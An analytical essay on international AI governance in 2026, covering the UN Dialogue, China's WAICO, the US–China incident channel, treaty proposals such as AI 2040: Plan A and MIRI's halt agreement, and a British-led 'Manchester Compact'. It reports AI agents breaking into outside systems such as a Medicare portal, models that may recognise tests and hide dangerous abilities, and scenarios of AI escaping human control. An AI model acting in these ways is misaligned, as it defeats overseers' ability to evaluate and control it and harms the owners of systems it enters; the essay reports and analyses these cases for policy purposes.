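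A broad agenda gives every country a reason to attend, but it leaves less time for each subject. Safety was one of four themes in a two-day meeting, and loss of control is only one part of safety.

### Why safety may come second

The consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity here means the computing power, data, skills and institutions that a country needs to build, adapt or judge AI systems.

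A minister who takes loss of control seriously could still reasonably rank capacity first. Tigrinya is spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into the language has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in text telling patients what they had been given intravenously, "antibiotics" into "insecticides". For a health ministry there, the urgent danger is a system that fails in the local language, and money, data and trained staff would help. The ministry can do almost nothing about whether a laboratory in California keeps control of its next model.

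Developing states also want access that a supplier cannot take away. The American embargo on foreign use of Mythos and Fable showed that even close allies can lose access. A country can run models with published weights on its own machines, so the supplier cannot cut it off. It can also keep sensitive data at home and adapt the models to local needs. But the developers of these models cannot see who is misusing them or switch them off. A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models might reduce the threat of cybercrime, but it would also remove the kind of access that poorer countries can best rely on. I know of no wording that would satisfy both aims, and the resolution simply asks the Dialogue to discuss both safe AI and open models.

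The third demand is for a voice. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. There is no voting in the Dialogue, and so far they have gained only a seat there. Civil society groups that met in Geneva after the Dialogue wanted inclusion to be more than symbolic and asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda.

Capacity and safety overlap. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English, and a filter designed for American users may miss a scam that runs through East African mobile money. A country that can test models in its own languages gains both capacity and safety. The Panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI. Richer states could pay for testing and computing power in return for poorer states' help in enforcing safety rules,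 but nobody has yet committed enough money to test whether such a bargain would work.

### China's version

China backs the UN as the main channel for AI governance but has also created its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xi Jinping presented it at a conference in Shanghai a year later as an answer to the call of the global South.

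Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to sign on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members. Asia Times wrote of Chinese "AI partnerships" with 28 nations at the Shanghai conference, which were probably the other 28 original signatories and not a separate set of deals.

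WAICO is independent of the UN, though its agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023.

Western specialists were less impressed. Speakers at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, with no Western and few African participants. The claim about African participation is doubtful, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African states among the first signatories, about a third of the total. Membership also does not mean that a country has sided with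 China. Kazakhstan signed three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains.

Much of what China offers remains a proposal. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the Shanghai conference produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan. Such plans normally state intentions and create no legal duties.

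The WAICO agreement is different because China's legislature has approved it. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first country to take that step. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South. In public, Chinese officials have described the agreement's shared aims and Shanghai headquarters, but have mentioned no limit on what a Chinese laboratory may train, test or publish. China has thus committed itself to hosting and supporting an organisation without restricting Chinese developers.

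Some official Chinese writing now treats the danger much more seriously than that. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

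The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues heard in July disagreed about when Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought this would happen only once policymakers saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Others thought recent models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. The *Qiushi* essay supports the second view, although publication there does not make it policy.

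### Can the UN reach the leading developers?

Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the UN has no direct authority over them. It can reach OpenAI or Anthropic only through the American government. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige the United States to regulate anyone. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them.

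The American government has not boycotted the process. It let resolution 79/325 pass and sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. This is consistent with Kratsios's position at the Security Council that governments may talk as long as the talks gain no authority.

Supporters of the UN can answer that common rules would have some force even without US support. If a hundred governments required the same independent safety test before a ministry or hospital could buy a model, developers would have a commercial reason to pass it. But countries that are asking for access to models are in a weak position to set conditions on it. Purchasing rules would also not cover models that laboratories keep for their own use, such as the internal OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

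The UN is also slow. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the two bodies, and will try to settle on priorities in 2027. The CyberGym score nearly quadrupled in less than half that time.

The specialists in July's discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. The specialists agreed that American engagement would make any multilateral forum more likely to succeed.

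## The case for a US–China agreement first

If the General Assembly can achieve little until the United States and China cooperate, those two governments could make the first agreement themselves. They started talking about AI again in 2026. By December they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

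### Why start with two?

The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power and nearly all frontier developers. A limit that both governments enforced would cover almost every laboratory that could soon build a much more dangerous system.

If the American government ordered its laboratories to stop handing AI research over to AI systems, a one-year pause could turn an American lead into a Chinese one. American officials would therefore want a matching Chinese order first, and Chinese officials have the same reason to want an American one. Neither government has this worry about countries such as Brazil or Kenya.

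Two states can also negotiate faster than 190, and together they could put pressure on the rest. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China is the main alternative supplier of hardware and openly downloadable models. If both refused to supply a third country, it would struggle to train a frontier model.

Supporters can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other states then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and nearly every country has since joined. But that treaty let the two superpowers keep their arsenals and asked most other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would be harder to negotiate because it would have to restrain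 the two states that wrote it.

### Beijing, May

The previous attempt at US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 during Biden's presidency, went badly. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and no second round followed.

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years, produced no agreement on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

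The US and Chinese governments had been discussing an AI safety protocol, and Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, had made the Chinese side more interested in one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the Chinese reaction in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by the Stanford project DigiChina. When Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. Lee thought this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyber attacks and communication in a crisis.

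In the same forum Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, wanted Washington to consider extending some protection to China for defensive uses.

China's motive affects what kind of deal is possible. A government that fears a rival's hacking model wants warnings, and preferably access to the model. It has less reason to want a cap that would also bind its own laboratories. Lee added that Beijing saw AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and would probably tighten rules while speeding up deployment.

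### Washington, September

US and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade talks. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

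Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He proposed that they continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and said people must keep AI under their control. Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

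Each government then published its own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
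| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version, a day later, used the ordinary term for AI. The difference is mostly a matter of taste, since the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But the American term could mislead readers, because a Super Intelligence Dialogue may cover today's chatbots and not machines far more capable than people.

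Both texts commit the governments only to exchanging views and setting up a channel. Neither contains a limit, a duty to report or a penalty. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Kratsios welcomed dialogue but repeated his warning about global governance. China described dialogue with the United States more warmly, as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

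The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has defined "incident" in its public account of the September deal. Berkowitz noted that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

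Before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. That threshold might exclude the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved two American companies and hurt nobody. US officials could reasonably have treated the attack as a domestic matter, but Chinese officials would have wanted to know about it because the next target might be a Chinese company.

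A broader definition could cover any AI agent that enters an outside system without permission. It would include the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the intrusions by Claude and Gemini models. But a rival would also learn from every alert what the newest models can do and where their developers' safeguards fail. Governments that expected to send embarrassing alerts every week would soon start withholding them.

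In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. An intrusion by an AI agent is harder to recognise than a nuclear detonation.

Even a good definition would not help a government that is unaware of an incident, as Australia's was for months after the Medicare breach. The channel connects only the two governments, so each still needs a domestic rule requiring its laboratories to report incidents quickly.

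A state could also use a channel to make false excuses. If it had broken into a rival's power grid on purpose, it could call and claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test. The rival would want to see logs before believing this, and the September texts do not require anyone to provide them.

A hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. The military hotline worked, but Beijing did not want to talk. An AI channel that technical staff run and use often for small exchanges might survive a political quarrel better than a line reserved for emergencies.

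### Shenzhen, November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use the next meeting to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He still described the incident channel as something the governments had agreed to establish.

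Testers could compare specific practices, such as how they isolate a model during a hacking exercise, which would be more useful than exchanging general views. They would have to leave out some results, because a detailed account of how to make a model find software flaws would help the other side's hackers.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The new American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect the same day. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi both had a strong interest in "SI" and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that aimed to control and suppress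 the technology.

An agreement is a weak basis for policy when its guardrails are undefined and it is known from one side's interview, but it may still be useful politically. Trump opposed new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but now an official who wants a more precise agreement can quote him in favour of some guardrails.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI before the deadline, and officials could count that as the exchange. But the leaders also had to cover tariffs, farm exports, oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and an understanding on AI in military decisions, so their discussion would not have been the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described. Officials may have held a separate session.

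Trump and Xi may soon get another chance, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could build some trust first.

Linking AI talks to trade negotiations gives them a powerful sponsor in the Treasury, but the talks may also falter if the trade relationship worsens. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, though both leaders want to maintain it. China has cut off security talks over other disputes before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

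### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The 2026 talks leave every laboratory free to build what it likes. Two groups of researchers have designed agreements that would not.

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings. In one, the race between American and Chinese developers ends with AI systems killing nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and keep control, but a small committee gains enormous power.

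*Plan A* starts with a deal in 2029. The parties make their AI research transparent and cap how capable AI systems may become. The cap delays superintelligence until 2040.

Transparency has to come early in this sequence. A government that cannot see its rival's research has to guess whether the rival is respecting the cap, and a nervous government will assume it isn't. Open research also has some value if the cap later fails, because each side would know better how close the other was to superintelligence.

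Capping capabilities is more direct than capping compute, since people care about what a model can do rather than how many operations went into it, but it is harder to apply. An inspector can in principle count chips and hours, whereas enforcing a capability cap requires testing the model. The UN's scientific panel found that models may recognise tests and hide dangerous abilities. A cap may therefore need a wide safety margin, and developers would complain that it blocked harmless systems too.

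The plan would give researchers 11 years between the deal and superintelligence. But people might still not learn to control superintelligence by 2040, and the plan has no cap for its first three years, before the deal. At the pace models improved in 2026, negotiators in 2029 would be dealing with much more capable systems than today's. By then both governments might also depend on those systems for their economies and armies, which would make a cap harder to accept.

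### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would halt the development of more capable general AI as soon as states signed, and for as long as the danger lasts.

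The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. That limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and probably about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Members would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, so that a laboratory could not get round the limit by improving an old model. Developers could train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision.

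A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues also want members to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. A joint technical body could also adjust the thresholds. The research ban is probably the most intrusive part of the proposal. Banning certain experiments and publications would affect universities and private conversations, whereas a compute cap mainly affects a few dozen companies with large data centres.

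People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe, and the technical body could make exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medicine. A hospital could keep using its scanning software and a company could keep using its chatbot, but neither could expect a much more capable general model.

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the coalition. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take what the proposal calls protective actions, starting with economic pressure and going as far as sabotage or force. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that the states making the threat would have accepted the same limits.

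Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. Developers have since had another year to get more out of the compute that the agreement would leave them.

### A date or a condition?

*Plan A* lets AI improve up to a cap and delays superintelligence until 2040. Scher and colleagues would stop progress in general AI well below today's frontier. They set no date for restarting and would allow it only when development can continue without the risk of catastrophe.

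A fixed end date is easier to win support for, because a president can tell companies and generals that they are giving up 11 years, and investors can plan for it. But if researchers in 2039 still could not say whether a superintelligent system would obey anyone, governments that had waited a decade would be under pressure to build one anyway.

A condition avoids this, but someone has to decide when developers have met it. Under the Institute's proposal, no member could resume alone, and a state that left could face protective actions. In practice, the United States and China would probably both have to agree before development resumed. A nervous government could then extend the halt for decades, and an impatient one would be tempted to declare the problem solved. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 offers one possible test. Its signatories wanted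 no superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support.

*Plan A* also has to settle who builds superintelligence in 2040. If the leading laboratory that year gets to build it, the plan will only have delayed the race until 2039. The parties would need to agree well in advance on which projects may proceed, who oversees them and who shares in the results.

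Some employees of AI companies want to prepare for a slowdown without choosing between these designs. In a 2026 statement they asked for tools to pace automated AI research. Such a tool might let an overseer see how much of a laboratory's compute goes to AI-run experiments, and reduce that share. It would be useful under either design, and also to a single government that wanted to slow its own laboratories for a month, so developers have reason to build it before any deal exists.

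A late decision would also do the most harm in automated research. If AI systems speed up their own improvement, a government that spends six months negotiating a pause may find that the models it wanted to restrain are several generations old.

### Would everyone else accept it?

A deal between two powers excludes most of the people it affects. Guterres objects to a handful of countries governing AI, and this deal would include only two. Taiwan is in an especially awkward position. Its factories make most of the advanced chips that a compute limit would restrict, but in DigiChina's forum Feifei Hung of the Asia Society warned that US–China negotiations increasingly determine Taiwan's fate without including it. In the September talks Xi raised AI and then asked Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence. Nothing indicates that the two leaders linked these subjects, but Taiwan's government has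 good reason to worry that they could.

Scher and colleagues can answer the charge that their agreement would be a cartel by pointing out that any state can join, and that the states leading it give up the same technology as everyone else. That is a good answer, since a cartel normally keeps the profits. It is less convincing on enforcement, because the two strongest members would have most of the means to sabotage an outsider, and smaller states would have little protection if the evidence against them was wrong.

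This objection is a bigger problem for *Plan A* because the plan ends in superintelligence. Whoever controls such a system in 2040 could have more power than any government in history. The AI Futures Project has taken this danger seriously since *AI 2027*. Even in that scenario's ending where people keep control of AI, a few of them are in charge of everyone else. The project said it was not recommending that ending. Transparent research would make it easier to catch an official or executive who secretly trained an AI to be loyal to himself. But if only two governments can see the research, their citizens and other countries still have to trust them.

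Cheating is a danger for both designs. The longer an honest state waits, the more a rival gains by continuing in secret. A hidden project that ran for three years during an 11-year delay might give its owner a lead that nobody could reverse. Besides relying on inspection, supporters argue that research bans make it harder to assemble scientists for a secret project without somebody talking, and that a state caught cheating would risk sabotage or force. Under the Institute's low cap, a cheat would also start a long way from superintelligence. If *Plan A*'s cap were close to the frontier of 2029, a cheat might not have far to go, but the honest parties would have more capable AI to help detect the cheating.

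The last objection is that neither government wants such a deal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and offer their draft as a guide for research and policy. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had used the name "Plan A" for the case in which governments have enough will to make a strong agreement and slow AI for perhaps ten years. He also planned for much less favourable cases, down to one in which only a small team inside the leading company is working on the problem. Supporters of a treaty should probably support some work on those cases too, in case there is never a treaty.

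The events of 2026 give the objection considerable support. Trump rejected strong regulation on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails, and Xi has called for human control without placing any public limit on Chinese laboratories. But after years in which the two governments held only one, fruitless meeting on AI, a single American model made Beijing take the subject more seriously. A worse incident than those of 2026 might change both governments' minds within days. Officials would then use whatever draft was ready, so it makes sense to work out the terms now.

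## The case for starting with a smaller group of states

A few willing states could draft an agreement now, without waiting for the United States and China. They could agree on how to test a frontier model, practise warning each other about incidents, and leave the text open for others to sign. Britain and several middle powers favour this approach, and Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

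### Why begin with the willing?

States that already agree about a danger can move quickly because they don't have to persuade states that deny it. They can also keep the agenda short, which the UN's Dialogue in Geneva could not do.

They would also gain practice. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by the London think tank Chatham House, argued that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. A test that officials had already run together would then be more useful than one they had to invent. An Australian official who had spent a year comparing results with colleagues in Singapore would also know whom to call there.

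However, the states with the most AI activity to restrain can stay out of a smaller group. If Australia, Canada and Norway had promised in early 2026 to warn one another of AI intrusions within 24 hours, none of them would have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner, because the evidence was in California. The promise would have helped only if the three had also refused to buy from developers that didn't report to them, and if the developers had cared about losing those sales.

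### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain started the current series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, called Bletchley unique in taking seriously the idea that the leading companies might succeed in building AGI.

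The British hosts were cautious about their Chinese guests. According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had written to her successor Rishi Sunak that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed there.

Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* correctly predicted that the summit would produce first steps but no new regulatory framework. Sunak set up the institute now called AISI, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) describes agreements between Britain and the United States on shared safety standards.

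In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would assess severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The Chinese laboratory now called Z.ai was one of the 16.

Later hosts broadened the agenda. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text contained too little on national security. The New Delhi summit in February 2026, where Kratsios rejected global governance, focused on access and development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which included little beyond calls for voluntary cooperation.

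So more states signed the summit declarations as the commitments on loss of control became weaker. This supports starting with a small group, though the one at Bletchley included both superpowers.

### What the institutes learned by testing together

The summits' most useful product may be a network of government testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. China did not take part.

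For the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, a model Meta had published. They checked its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a document. Small differences in method affected the results. A treaty that requires developers to "pass safety tests" means little if two institutes can score the same model differently.

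Members then tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Another AI model graded the answers, and people had to check its grades. In a third exercise, in 2025, members tested AI agents for leaking sensitive information, assisting fraud and carrying out cyber attacks. Scores are harder to interpret for agents, since one that fails to commit a fraud may only have misread a web page. Somebody therefore has to review the steps it took.

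None of these exercises was designed to test whether people could keep control of a frontier model. The institutes used them to learn how to get comparable answers to easier questions, and it is hard to see how states could skip that stage.

Britain's AI Safety Institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped the word in June. In December the international network of these institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Under the new name, members aim to improve the science of measuring AI, but the network doesn't decide which systems are safe enough to release. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and having American testers in the network matters more than keeping "safety" in its name.

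Britain's own institute has a similar difficulty. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that it keeps the country in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Developers voluntarily let the institute examine their models, and they might allow less access if they expected each finding to reach a regulator.

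### A call from 20 countries

In September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, tried to go further. They published a two-page paper and looked for allies by text message. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired for seven years.

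The leaders issued their joint text on 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they asked three groups to act:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
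- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as Western countries such as Germany and Australia. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated the main point in a social media post reported in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). But no company in the signatory countries competes with the best American and Chinese laboratories, and the governments of Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories.

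The call goes further than the Geneva summary because it includes mandatory tests. It is weak on the institution, asking UN members only to "explore" one. Aguirre (2026), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN but said the urgency required practical solutions.

### The letter of 29 November

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer, Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, called Britain the leading middle power for AI but found that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority. Burnham has since admitted that he needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a POLITICO analysis.

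By September, Burnham was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He made his strongest case on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He had just received a four-page letter from AISI's directors and published it that afternoon.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. Present safety methods have "significant limitations", and nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits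 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell believed, again with high uncertainty, that if development continues as it is, AI could improve faster than people's means of supervising it.

This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but the institute had seen the limits of current methods when its own test runs went wrong in July.

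Burnham went further than the directors, who had said only that capabilities *could* outrun control. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The directors' weaker claim is enough to support his case, though, because a government that waited for certainty about self-improving AI would probably act too late.

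He also told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some of that rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI.

### What would be in the Manchester Compact?

So far the compact consists of four principles, which Burnham calls guardrails. He credited the word to Trump and wanted everyone to be "talking the same language".

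| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How a developer would prove this for a system more capable than today's |
| **Transparency** | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and which government hears first |
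| **Independent checks** | Outside experts verify that developers are managing the risks | Who appoints the experts, and what follows a bad finding |
| **AI for good** | Developers build for uses such as science and medicine, and keep models from bad actors | Who decides which users, or which countries, are bad actors |

Burnham told the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which his office's announcement didn't mention. Embedded inspectors would see far more than outsiders who test a finished model. They could have watched OpenAI's agents in July, when the company didn't notice what the agents were doing. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who published the transcript, doubted that developers would be so open. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

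The fourth guardrail may cause the most trouble abroad, because Burnham wants developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Kenya's president signed the September call for states not to widen the gap in access to AI. After the American embargo on Mythos and Fable, he could fairly ask who chooses the good actors.

The timetable is short. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, where Trump hands the G20 presidency to Burnham. Ministers and officials would then negotiate during 2027 and try to finish by the leaders' summit, to be held in Manchester according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Enikos reports that Britain's first task will be to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. That is sensible, because engineers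 can discuss how to isolate a hacking test without first settling their views on global governance.

The announcement does not specify a legal form, compute threshold or penalty. Burnham's office has not said whether he needs all G20 members to agree. The G20 works by consensus, and in September its ministers accepted only flexible principles that preserve each member's right to make its own policy. Enikos' headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which would let him go ahead without the reluctant members. But a coalition of rich countries would revive the complaint that a few states are writing rules for everyone.

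Britain is also asking other countries for checks that it hasn't written into its own law. Its government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A working law would make a better case for independent checks than four principles, even if, as ministers can argue, it would reach few frontier developers. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be an obvious company to try it on.

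### What could a coalition threaten or offer?

Carney made the political case in Davos in January 2026, when he urged middle powers to act together so that they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, argued that the country needed more "control and leverage" over AI. She promised a plan for AI hardware and more work with allies, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). The American embargo made the argument more urgent. By October, middle powers increasingly recognised that they needed to cooperate, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which called for Britain to help.

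Two proposals from November 2025 differ on how a coalition should use its strength. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, Alex Amadori and three colleagues proposed that middle powers agree on a ban and use trade restrictions to bring others in. The pressure would grow with the membership until even the superpowers found it better to join. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by a large group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio, proposed that such countries pool their money, talent and computing power to build advanced AI themselves. A successful joint laboratory would give its members influence that other countries could not take away, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

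Chip-making equipment looks like a small group's strongest source of leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and tools, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these countries stopped deliveries together, they could slow the growth of computing power everywhere.

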